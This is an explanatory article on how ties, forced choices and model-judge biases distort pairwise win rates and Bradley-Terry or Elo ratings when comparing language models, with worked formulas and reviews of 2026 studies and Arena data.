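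Ties should count in full in that cost analysis. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who lets the model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. Doing the task takes the expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's attempt takes 109. With a hypothetical model that wins 20% of the time and ties 15%, an expert who redoes everything except the wins spends an average of 109 + 0.80 × 404 = 432 minutes per task, which is longer than working without the model. If the expert also keeps the ties, the average falls to 109 + 0.65 × 404 = 372 minutes, and the model saves time. (The model's own running time adds only a few minutes.) The expert has no reason to redo work that is already as good as their own, so the combined rate of wins and ties is the right measure for this decision.

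This measure is less suitable for tracking progress over many releases, because every model approaches 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their metric has no upper limit, since they could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models. But with the human baseline, GPT-5.5 can gain only 15 more points. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* avoids this ceiling with a variant of the benchmark that gives each model an Elo rating relative to a reference model. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857.

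### Arena: dropping the undecided votes

Arena's older publications already mixed two rules for ties. *What's up with Llama 3?*, a 2024 post by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, has a chart of win rates that leaves out ties and a table that counts each tie as half a win. The table gives Meta's Llama 3 70B a win rate of 54.1% against all opponents. The post also reports win rates of 47.7% to 51.3% against five leading models, apparently without ties, since only then do the percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins. About 32% of the battles against those five models were ties. If Llama 3 tied equally often with everyone else, its 54.1% would be about 56% without ties, so the published percentages understate how much its win rate fell against the leading models.

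Since 12 May 2026, Arena's leaderboards have combined votes from two different designs. In March, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two random models. Arena started counting new votes from these battles on 12 May and planned to add the earlier ones over the following month. Users can skip the vote, but Arena doesn't use skipped votes, so every counted vote from these chats is a choice of A or B.

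Dropping the skips moves a win rate away from 50% even if the models stay the same. Suppose a model has a p of 70% in both kinds of battle, and 35.7% of ordinary battles are ties. Its W in ordinary battles is then 62.9%. If a fifth of all votes now come from direct chats, where its win rate is 70%, its W over all votes rises to 64.3%. An analyst who compares this with a figure from before May could mistake the change in counting for an improvement. The effect on Arena's own ratings depends on how its rating model treats ties.

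A skip is also harder to interpret than a tie. The user may have found both answers good or both bad, or may not have wanted to judge them in the middle of a chat. Arena doesn't report the share of votes that were skipped. It does report that prompts in these battles tend to be longer, harder and more often about programming, so some of the missing ties might not have occurred anyway. The votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena corrects its ratings for both biases.

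### What is lost when "tie" and "both bad" are merged?

All of these measures treat two excellent answers and two useless ones alike. In the large Arena log, voters chose "tie" and "both are bad" about equally often, so when the two votes are merged into one category, a tie could easily be either.

Merging "both good" and "both bad" ties distorts the wins-or-ties rate most. If 50 of X's 60 ties were "both bad", the judge rejected X's answer on at least half of all prompts, even though its 90% rate makes X look good. GDPval has less of this problem because its baseline is the work of experienced professionals, although Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis ignores the possibility that the human's work is also poor.

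Counting "both are bad" votes as ties can also make a test set look more saturated when judges are becoming less satisfied. In the fourteen unchanged pairs of models that Chen and colleagues followed, the increase in "both are bad" votes alone would have raised the merged tie rate from 34.2% to 42.0%, if ordinary ties had stayed at their average for the whole log. A developer who saw only the merged rate might retire prompts as too easy, even though the added ties came from prompts that both models had failed and on which a better model could still win.

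One remedy is to give each side half a win for a good tie and nothing for a bad one. If 50 of X's ties are bad and 10 are good, X scores 35% and the baseline 15%. If 10 are bad and 50 are good, X scores 55% and the baseline 35%. The gap equals the net win rate of 20 points in both cases, but the lower scores in the first case show that many of the answers were unacceptable.

Losses vary in severity, from a slightly thinner report to a dangerous diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a new group of experts to grade GPT-5's losing work. Roughly 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including the roughly 3% of all ratings that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new experts preferred GPT-5's work. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", which means that a client could have used the work.

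The same follow-up would be useful for wins, because a judge who sees two unusable answers may still vote for the less bad one, and that vote is logged as an ordinary win. The number of "both bad" votes is therefore a lower bound on the number of prompts where both versions failed.

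## What happens when a judge must choose between two equally good answers?

A judge that must pick a winner can't declare a tie, even when both answers are equally good, so the rules for counting ties don't apply. If its votes on such prompts split evenly, they pull the win rate towards 50%, just as ties counted as half a win would. But if the judge favours one version on these prompts, that version can win overall even if its answers are worse on every prompt where quality differs.

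### The forced-choice formula

Let q be the share of saturated prompts on which the judge picks the new version. As before, p is the new version's win rate on the other prompts. Nobody can calculate it from the vote totals any more, because votes on saturated prompts now count as wins and losses too. Out of N prompts, the new version wins qsN of the saturated ones and p(1 − s)N of the rest, so

W = s·q + (1 − s)p

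Subtracting ½ splits the lead into two parts:

W − ½ = s(q − ½) + (1 − s)(p − ½)

If q is 50%, the first part is zero, which leaves the dilution formula for ties. For any other q, the two parts can have opposite signs, and when they do, the proof that ties can't reverse a lead no longer applies.

Suppose that 80% of prompts are saturated, so both versions answer them equally well, and that the judge picks the new version on 55% of those. If the new version wins only 40% of the other prompts, its overall win rate is W = 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 52%. The new version wins overall even though it is worse on the prompts where quality differs.

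A lean can also hide an improvement. If s is still 80%, q is 45% and p is 70%, then W is exactly 50%.

The worse version wins overall when q is greater than ½ + (½ − p)(1 − s)/s. That threshold falls quickly as prompts saturate:

| s | Threshold for q if p = 40% | If p = 25% | If p = 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 52.5% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |

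At s = 95%, a lean of three points is enough for a version that loses every prompt on which quality differs. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the misleading W. (Coin-flip votes have a separate cost, which is that they make the result less precise.)

### Do judges pick at random?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. They still named winners, and on average only 13.6% of the verdicts on a task went against the majority, compared with more than 40% expected from coin tosses. So on most tasks the choices were far from random, even though the scores showed almost no difference in quality.

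A judge's consistent preferences don't necessarily change q. A judge that likes bullet points will pick the new version on some saturated prompts and the old one on others, and these choices may cancel out. They stop cancelling out when one version has the favoured feature more often, as happens when a release changes the model's style.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured how strongly judges can favor an answer that looks better sourced but contains no new facts. They took 200 answers to questions that require combining several facts, and made a copy of each with added source titles, citation markers and similar labels. GPT-5.5 preferred the labeled copy 85.8% of the time, although it could declare a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain the effect.

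If a new release started adding such labels to every answer and GPT-5.5 reacted as strongly, the release's W would be at least 68% at s = 80%, even if p were zero. Real releases change in subtler ways, but the reversal example used a lean of only five points.

The choice of judge matters too. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected pairs of answers that two strong models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, such as two that both recommended soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar. Yang and colleagues then checked how often each of 20 models picked its own answer, and found that more capable models were often no less biased towards themselves. A developer who lets the new version judge itself against its predecessor therefore risks a q above 50%.

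### A test against answer keys

It is hard to tell whether such leanings spoil a ranking of models without knowing the correct ranking. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) therefore used five benchmarks with answer keys: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult exam questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (mixed reasoning tasks). They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers, and ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark.

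Remeli and Hardt had a judge model compare two answers to the same question without seeing the answer key. The judge had to choose the answer it considered more likely to be correct and couldn't declare a tie. They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single strength, and compared the result with the ranking by accuracy.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge couldn't choose between them on correctness. Pairs with two right answers are saturated on correctness, and those with two wrong answers correspond to "both bad" votes. Remeli and Hardt report that 26 to 37% of pairs had exactly one right answer, depending on the benchmark, which leaves some pairs unaccounted for.

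Remeli and Hardt measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as judge, tau averaged 0.80 over the five benchmarks, so about 10% of model pairs were in the wrong order. When they kept only the comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong, tau fell to 0.68, with 16% of pairs in the wrong order. A judge choosing at random would have averaged a tau of zero.

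Keeping only the comparisons with exactly one right answer improved some rankings. On GSM8K, the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 26 to 12 of 351 (7.4% to 3.4%). On BBH, it fell from six to three of 78 (7.7% to 3.8%). Most of the votes were discarded to get these gains, so those votes had been making the rankings worse. Rankings on SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond did not improve, possibly because too few comparisons remained (3,061 and 1,956).

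### What the judge was reacting to

Remeli and Hardt traced part of the signal in the uninformative pairs to a fault they call echo. Some models don't stop after their final answer but repeat it, or start inventing and answering new questions. To test whether this affected the judge, they took 500 pairs of BBH answers without echo, in which both answers were right or both wrong, and pasted three extra copies of the question and answer onto one of them. The judge here was OpenAI's o3:

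| Version of the pair | Judge picks answer A |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 65% |
| Repeated text added to A | 29% |
| Repeated text added to B | 81% |

The difference between the two altered versions was 52 percentage points. On 108 pairs with one right answer, it was 7 points, which chance could explain. With that smaller sample, the true difference could still be as large as 21 points, but the judge clearly relied on echo much less when it could choose by correctness.

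When correctness doesn't decide between two answers, votes follow surface features, and a developer could win many of them by teaching a model when to stop. But a ranking built entirely from such votes still put 84% of model pairs in the right order. More accurate models echoed less, so the judge's preferences favoured them too. In the formula, the model with the higher p usually also had a q above 50%, so both parts of its lead had the same sign.

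Both readings fit the data, but the reassuring one depends on the link between surface features and accuracy, which was strong here because the models differed so much. On BBH, the share of answers with echo ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model.

### Would the rankings hold for two versions of one model?

Two successive releases from a large developer will probably both stop when they should, so echo won't distinguish them. That leaves length, formatting and tone, all of which a developer can change without changing accuracy.

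Remeli and Hardt also left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Restoring them on GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. This is mildly encouraging, but few of the 820 possible pairs among 41 models are close in accuracy, so tau could stay high even if the judge did badly on every pair that resembles two successive releases.

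Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had small models compare school texts for readability, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text both times on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. On those closest pairs, Gemma 3 4B did so only 9% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 72%, yet their overall rankings matched the teachers' about equally well.

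Brocai and Becker conclude that pairs of answers far apart in quality determine a ranking, so a judge can settle close pairs by length and still rank well. This defence of model judges works for a long leaderboard but not for two similar versions, where most pairs are close and too few are distant to outweigh them. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more when leaderboards compare models of nearly equal strength.

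Models trained on a judge's preferences are a harder case, because they can pick up the features the judge favours whether or not they become more accurate. This breaks the link between those features and accuracy, which had protected the rankings. Remeli and Hardt didn't test such models. The closest evidence is a small experiment by Zhao and colleagues with four variants of a question-answering system, in which citation-like labels improved a variant's standing under ordinary judging.

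### Position and length

Position effects are the best-known bias, but they do less harm here than effects of style, because random ordering keeps them from moving q.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far one position's win rate was from 50% for 21 judge models. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was generally smaller for stronger models. But the position effect also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on machine-written summaries, and the model picked the answer shown second in both orders 794 times and the answer shown first in both orders once. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no position effect in the same model when it compared answers to factual questions.

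A version's answers keep their length in either order, so length can affect q. In one test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers, though it penalised obvious padding. Across fifteen judges, the estimated preference for elaboration was strongest in small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. However, the samples for those two were very small, and GPT-5.5's reaction to citations shows that even a strong judge can have a pronounced preference about presentation.

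### What the usual remedies repair

The standard remedy for position effects is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This removes the risk that one version happens to come second more often, and it shows how often position decided the vote. But if the judge must always choose, the expected W is the same as under random ordering. When the verdicts disagree, each version has won once, and the tie gives each half a win, which is the average of the two verdicts. In the reversal example, W stays at 52%.

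Xu and colleagues saw the same limit in practice. When judges favoured elaborate answers, simple win counts identified 61% of the best answers. Judging in both orders also identified 61%, since a judge that prefers the longer answer will prefer it in either position.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) applied the two-order rule to five current judges on 4,000 Arena comparisons in which a human voter had picked a winner. The judges were consistent across orders on 78 to 89% of comparisons, and 12 to 22% ended as ties. Tau between the judges' and the voters' rankings of nine models ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even under the two-order rule, Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than voters did. This doesn't prove that Luna was wrong, because voters have surface preferences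 too, but it shows that judges' preferences still affect the results under this rule.

Style adjustment goes after those tastes directly. The evaluator estimates how much the judge favours longer answers and subtracts that from the scores. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't supply this estimate if every answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. Suppose the judge's choice depends on

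quality + c × length

where c is the judge's taste for length. Lowering c and crediting long answers with correspondingly more quality leaves every predicted vote unchanged. With up to 26 times as many comparisons, the votes still contained no information about c.

The adjustment therefore assumes that length and quality are unrelated. Where they are related, it also discounts real quality. On machine-written summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, adjusting for length lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. Leaderboards can estimate a length effect because each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, but the estimate still mixes the judge's length preference with any real benefit of detail. Xu and colleagues separate the two by showing the judge the same content at two lengths, so that only its length preference can explain the choice.

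A tie option instead lets the judge avoid the arbitrary choice. In the reversal example, the worse version falls behind once the judge declares ties on more than half of the saturated prompts, even if the judge still tends to favor that version on the rest.

It is difficult to get a judge to declare ties on the right prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could declare a tie on 3,662 pairs of answers that had received equal scores when judged separately but differed in quality. It named a winner on 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so it had good reason not to tie. GPT-5.5 could also declare ties on the citation pairs, but it mostly named a winner without good reason.

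Zhao and colleagues tried stricter instructions that told the judges to ignore citations and declare a tie between equivalent answers. Worse answers with citations no longer won, but the judges also missed real differences. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion but one left out a necessary step. Two human annotators agreed on the better answer in 91 pairs. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time and declared ties on nearly all the rest, which would heavily dilute a win rate.

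A two-step procedure did better. A model first rewrote both answers in a common format, keeping the reasoning but removing the citation styling, and then compared them. With this procedure, the three commercial judges picked the better answer 97 to 100% of the time, but it cost more than five times as much as a single verdict.

### Why votes for A or B can't reveal indifference

Without a tie option, an evaluator can't recover the missing ties afterwards. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this in a paper for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. For a given prompt, let α be the share of judgements with no real preference, and let μ be the share that favour the new version minus the share that favour the old one. If judges without a preference toss a fair coin, the new version's share of the votes is

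(1 + μ) / 2

The formula doesn't contain α, so votes for A or B determine only μ. The share without a preference can be anything from zero to 1 − |μ|.

If 60% of votes on a prompt go to the new version, μ is 20%. Every judge may have had a preference, with 60% favoring the new version and 40% the old, or 20% may have preferred the new version while the other 80% chose at random. No number of further votes can distinguish these cases. Asking the same judges again doesn't reveal α either, although it does show how much their tastes consistently differ.

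If judges may abstain, α is the share of abstentions, and μ is still the difference between the two sides' shares. Arena's direct-chat battles lose information about abstentions because the site doesn't use skipped votes.

The most favourable assumption for forced choice is that undecided judges flip a fair coin. If they lean towards one version, as GPT-5.5 did towards citations, the votes don't determine μ either. In practice, a tie option measures only how often the judge says it has no preference, and Zhao and colleagues found that this depends on the instructions.

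An evaluator who can estimate s and q separately can still work back to the win rate where quality differs, by rearranging the forced-choice formula:

p = (W − s·q) / (1 − s)

The tie rate from a trial run with a tie option gives a rough estimate of s. Having the judge compare answers known to be equally good, written in each version's usual style, gives a rough estimate of q. In the reversal example, (0.52 − 0.44) / 0.20 recovers the p of 40%. The estimate of q has to be accurate, because an error of one point in q shifts p by four points at s = 80% and by 19 points at s = 95%.

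## What do Bradley-Terry and Elo assume about ties, and do the data agree?

Most leaderboards publish a rating for each model instead of a win rate for each pair. The formula that computes these ratings from pairwise votes needs a rule for ties, and the usual rule treats a tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong. When ties come from saturated prompts, that inference is wrong, and it shrinks the gaps between ratings.

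### From votes to ratings

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, λ, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, A wins 75% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every strength doesn't change the predictions.

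The Elo scale, from chess, expresses the same strengths as ratings. A rating R is 400 × log₁₀ λ plus a constant, which gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 90.9% chance that the higher-rated model wins. A gap of 200 points means a 76% chance, and 100 points means 64%. The 9-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval means 51.3%.

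Converting a published gap to odds requires knowing the scale. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe Arena's scores as fitted coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1,000. If the coefficients are natural logarithms, the multiplier must be 400 / ln 10, or about 174, for 400 points to mean odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying by 400 instead would make every gap 2.3 times as large.

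Chess players improve and decline, so the Elo system updates both ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. If A has 1200 points, B has 1000, and K is 20, A's expected result is 0.76. If they tie, A loses 20 × (0.76 − 0.5) = 5.2 points and B gains as many, so the ratings become 1194.8 and 1005.2. A loses more points from this tie than the 4.8 it would have gained from a win. Thirteen ties in a row would cut the gap from 200 points to 97.

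Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* explains that Elo was designed to track changing skill, while a language model's skill stays more or less constant. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, regardless of their order, and finds the strengths that make those votes most probable.

Ties don't fit into this calculation. The probabilities of A winning and B winning already add up to 100%, so a tie has a probability of zero, as Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, point out. They call the usual workaround, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, a heuristic. For two models, the best fit under that rule is the one whose predicted win probability equals W:

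gap = 400 × log₁₀(W / (1 − W))

Elo ratings drift towards the same gap, because A loses points on average when its expected result is above W and gains them when it is below. Either way, when saturated prompts shift W, they also shift the ratings.

### One strength for every prompt

Bradley-Terry gives each model a single strength, so the gap between two models should be the same on poems, proofs and questions about capital cities. In Chiang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on Python games and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 Elo points. Both figures are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

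Unequal gaps matter because the fit uses the average win probability, which doesn't convert to the average gap. Suppose A is 400 points ahead on half the prompts and level with B on the other half. The average gap is 200 points, but W is 70.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 151 points. The 49-point shortfall doesn't come from how ties are counted, because it would be the same if a judge had to pick a winner every time and tossed a coin on the level prompts.

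Counting a tie as half a win also assumes that the tie is evidence about the models' relative ability. A geography professor and a first-year student will both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but that doesn't show they know the same amount of geography. If the professor starts with a higher rating, counting each such tie as half a win still moves the two ratings closer together.

### What saturation does to a rating gap

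Take a new version that is 200 points ahead on the unsaturated prompts, which means a p of 76%, and let every saturated prompt end in a tie. The dilution formula gives W, and the conversion above gives the gap that a leaderboard would report:

| Saturated share (s) | W | Reported gap | Largest possible gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.0% | 200 | no limit |
| 30% | 68.2% | 132 | 301 |
| 50% | 63.0% | 92 | 191 |
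| 70% | 57.8% | 55 | 108 |
| 90% | 52.6% | 18 | 35 |

The last column converts the highest possible W, 1 − s/2, into a gap:

400 × log₁₀((2 − s) / s)

At s = 70%, a version that beat its predecessor on every single prompt with room for improvement would be only 108 points ahead.

Multiplying the reported gap by a fixed factor can't undo the compression, because large gaps shrink by a larger proportion than small ones. At s = 70%, a true gap of 50 points becomes 15, 200 becomes 55, 400 becomes 87 and 800 becomes 105. A series of large improvements would appear to level off, because the first 400 points add 87 to the reported gap and the next 400 add only 18.

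Real leaderboards have gaps in the range where this matters. LMArena's software package for computing ratings, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example based on the release of 140,000 conversations, in which the top ten models span only 63 points, from Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1124 to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061. A 63-point gap on the Elo scale corresponds to a W of 59%. If ties counted as half a win and made up 35.7% of votes, as in the large Arena log, p would be 64% and the gap without ties would be about 99 points.

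Excluding ties restores the 200-point gap in the table, but only because every saturated prompt there ended in a tie. If the judge had picked winners at random on those prompts, there would be no ties to exclude and the gap would still be 55 points.

### Why gaps from different prompts don't add up

Under Bradley-Terry, rating gaps add, so if A is 200 points above B and B is 200 points above C, A is 400 points above C. Leaderboards rely on this to rank models that have rarely or never been compared directly, and developers rely on it when they add up the gains from several releases.

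Saturation keeps rating gaps from adding up even when every comparison uses the same prompts. Suppose those 200-point steps hold on unsaturated prompts and 70% of prompts are saturated for each pair. The measured gap is then 55 points between A and B and 55 between B and C, which add up to 109 before rounding, but comparing A with C directly gives 87. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of votes on all three pairs gives 47 points for each step and 95 between A and C, so it matches none of the direct comparisons.

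The problem gets worse when the prompts change between comparisons. Suppose the developer compares B with C on a harder set, where s is 30%, and later compares A with B on everyday chat, where s is 70%. The measured gaps are 132 and 55 points, which add up to 187, but a direct comparison of A with C would give 226 points on the harder set and 87 on everyday chat.

Adding rating gaps can also underestimate the direct gap on a fixed set of prompts. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, C handles 40, B handles those and 30 more, and A handles all of B's and another 20. A model wins when it handles a prompt that its opponent doesn't, and all other comparisons tie. W is 65% for B against C, 60% for A against B, and 75% for A against C, which gives rating gaps of 108, 70 and 191 points. The first two gaps add up to 178, less than the direct gap of 191. The net win rates do add up (30% + 20% = 50%),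 because both steps used the same prompts and each model improved only on prompts that its predecessor had failed. Whether a sum of rating gaps is too high or too low depends on which prompts tied in each comparison, and the ratings don't include that information.

### Two formulas that leave room for ties

Statisticians extended Bradley-Terry to cover ties more than fifty years ago. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains where two of these extensions come from and uses them to train language models on tied pairs of answers.

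Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge can't notice very small differences. In their model, the judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold:

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / ((λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A))

ν (nu) is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. The formula multiplies B's strength by ν when calculating A's chance of winning, and A's strength by ν when calculating B's. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When ν is 1, that chance is zero and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

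Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

Here ν ≥ 0, and ν = 0 gives plain Bradley-Terry. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at λ_A / λ_B however many ties there are. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't have this property.

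Both models make ties likelier as the strengths approach each other. To see this in Davidson's formula, divide the top and bottom by √(λ_Aλ_B) and write x for √(λ_A/λ_B):

P(tie) = 2ν / (x + 1/x + 2ν)

A positive number plus its reciprocal is smallest when the number is 1, so the probability of a tie is highest when the strengths are equal. Dividing the Rao-Kupper formula by λ_Aλ_B leads to the same argument, with λ_A/λ_B in place of its square root. Without the square root, the sum grows faster as the strengths move apart, so ties also disappear faster. If equal models tie half the time, as Chen, Yang and colleagues assume, the two formulas predict these tie rates:

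| Gap in Elo points | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 39% | 46% |
| 400 | 20% | 37% |
| 800 | 3% | 17% |

The two models also differ in how well they undo the compression. In the earlier example with a true gap of 200 points and 70% of prompts saturated, the new version wins 22.8% of comparisons and loses 7.2%. Davidson's model, fitted to this one pair, recovers the full 200 points because wins and losses are still in the ratio 76 to 24. Rao and Kupper's model gives 116 points. As the saturated share s approaches 100%, Rao and Kupper's estimate falls towards 100 points, while the estimate from half-tie scoring falls towards zero.

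But a leaderboard usually uses one value of ν for all pairs. Consider a light revision of an older model that differs from it on 20% of prompts and wins 90% of those. Davidson's model needs a ν of about 6.7 to reproduce 80% ties and a 9-to-1 ratio of wins to losses. With that ν, any two equally strong models should tie 87% of the time. If other pairs tie in only a third of their comparisons, the shared ν has to be much lower, and many of the revision's ties will then count as evidence that it is hardly better than the original.

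Both formulas depend only on the ratio of the two models' strengths, so two excellent models should tie as often as two poor ones if the gaps are equal. If prompts are saturated, the excellent pair should tie more often, at least when "both bad" votes are kept separate. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* presents a chess model that allows ties to become more common as both players get stronger.

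A threshold explains why a judge might declare A tied with B and B tied with C, but prefer A to C: two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Huang and colleagues class this pattern as a contradiction, together with cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the pattern with ties doesn't prove that the judge was inconsistent.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues rephrase each prompt in several ways and keep only the versions that produce few cycles. They subtract cycles made up entirely of ties from the count of bad cycles. A prompt on which every model ties therefore passes the filter easily, while one that separates the models may fail. If the filter works this way on a large set, the remaining prompts will be more saturated than the original set.

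### A separate threshold for each pair

Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of the same model tie more often than unrelated models, so a single threshold can't be right for every pair. A more flexible approach gives each pair its own threshold, η_ij. In Rao and Kupper's model, the threshold is log ν.

The drawback is the number of thresholds. A leaderboard of 55 models has 1,485 pairs, and many of them have few votes. The thresholds can instead be built from a small set of numbers per model. In the simplest case each model i has one number, g_i, and

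η_ij = g_i + g_j

This needs 55 numbers, one per model, instead of 1,485, one per pair. A model that gives short, conventional answers might get a high g, because judges find it hard to rank its answers above or below another model's. Adding more numbers per model lets the thresholds capture relationships between particular models, such as two releases from the same company that tie unusually often with each other but not with the rest.

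Adding parameters always improves a model's fit to the votes used for fitting. With a free threshold for every pair, the model can reproduce each pair's tie rate exactly, even if it describes ties incorrectly. Checking its predictions on held-out votes is a more useful test.

If Davidson's model has a separate tie parameter for each pair, that parameter can be adjusted to match the pair's observed tie rate, whatever the strengths are. The ties then place no constraint on the strengths, which depend only on wins and losses. The ratings are therefore exactly the same as those from deleting every tie and fitting plain Bradley-Terry, though Davidson's model can also predict how often a pair will tie.

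A tie threshold fitted to a pair of model versions can account for the share of prompts that are saturated for that pair. But the same threshold applies to every prompt, so the predicted chance of a tie is the same for a question about Australia's capital as for a hard proof.

### A case where Davidson's model fitted badly

Modelling ties explicitly doesn't guarantee a better result. Wainer compared machine-learning algorithms across many data sets, counting a win for the more accurate algorithm, or a tie if the difference was small relative to the noise in the measurements. Some ties came from saturation. On a data set called clean1, for example, four of five algorithms scored 100%.

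Wainer then tried four ways of handling the ties. One counted each tie as a full win for both algorithms, another as half a win for each, and a third ignored ties. The fourth was Davidson's model. Wainer scored them with WAIC, a measure of expected prediction error on which lower is better:

| Treatment of ties | 5 algorithms, 20 data sets | 10 algorithms, 50 data sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full win for both | 42.4 | 225.5 |
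| Half a win for each | 41.4 | 223.8 |
| Ignored | 40.3 | 227.6 |
| Davidson's model | 118.6 | 873.0 |

These scores exaggerate the difference because Davidson's model had to predict the number of ties as well as the wins. The simple rules altered or removed the ties before fitting, which made their task easier. In a second check, which is stronger evidence, ranges that should have contained 90% of the observed counts in the larger comparison contained only 58% under Davidson's model and at least 96% under each simple rule.

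Wainer rightly calls the result unexpected. Once ties are set aside, Davidson's formula reduces to plain Bradley-Terry, so it should predict wins about as well as the rule that ignores ties, unless the ties distorted the estimated strengths. That could happen if some pairs of algorithms tied far more often than their overall strengths implied. The formula as Wainer writes it may also be at fault. Wainer says the win probability applies when there is no tie but leaves the term for ties in the denominator, which would make the probability too low if the software used it that way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Davidson's idea, though it is a good reason to test a tie model before trusting it.

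The three simple rules fitted about equally well, but the choice between them still affects how much progress is measured. For the same pair, half-tie scoring can give a gap of 55 points, while ignoring ties can give 200.

### What happens when a rating system skips draws?

If a tie is good evidence that two models are equal, a rating system that ignores ties should make worse predictions. Tang and colleagues tested this in October 2025 on three Arena datasets, which cover 55 text models, 13 search assistants and 17 models that read images.

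Tang and colleagues replayed the votes in chronological order with four rating systems: Elo, an online version of Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. Glicko-2 comes from chess and also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, while TrueSkill was designed to match players on Xbox Live. Before each vote, the system predicted a win, loss or draw from the current ratings, then updated them with the actual result. They compared this procedure with one that skipped the update after every draw, but still included draws when measuring prediction accuracy.

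Skipping draws removes 30 to 40% of the updates, and having fewer updates might itself change the accuracy. As a control, Tang and colleagues also skipped the same number of updates chosen at random. The average changes in accuracy, relative to the ordinary procedure, were:

| Rating system | Random updates skipped | Draw updates skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elo | −0.1% | +3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | −0.1% | +1.1% |
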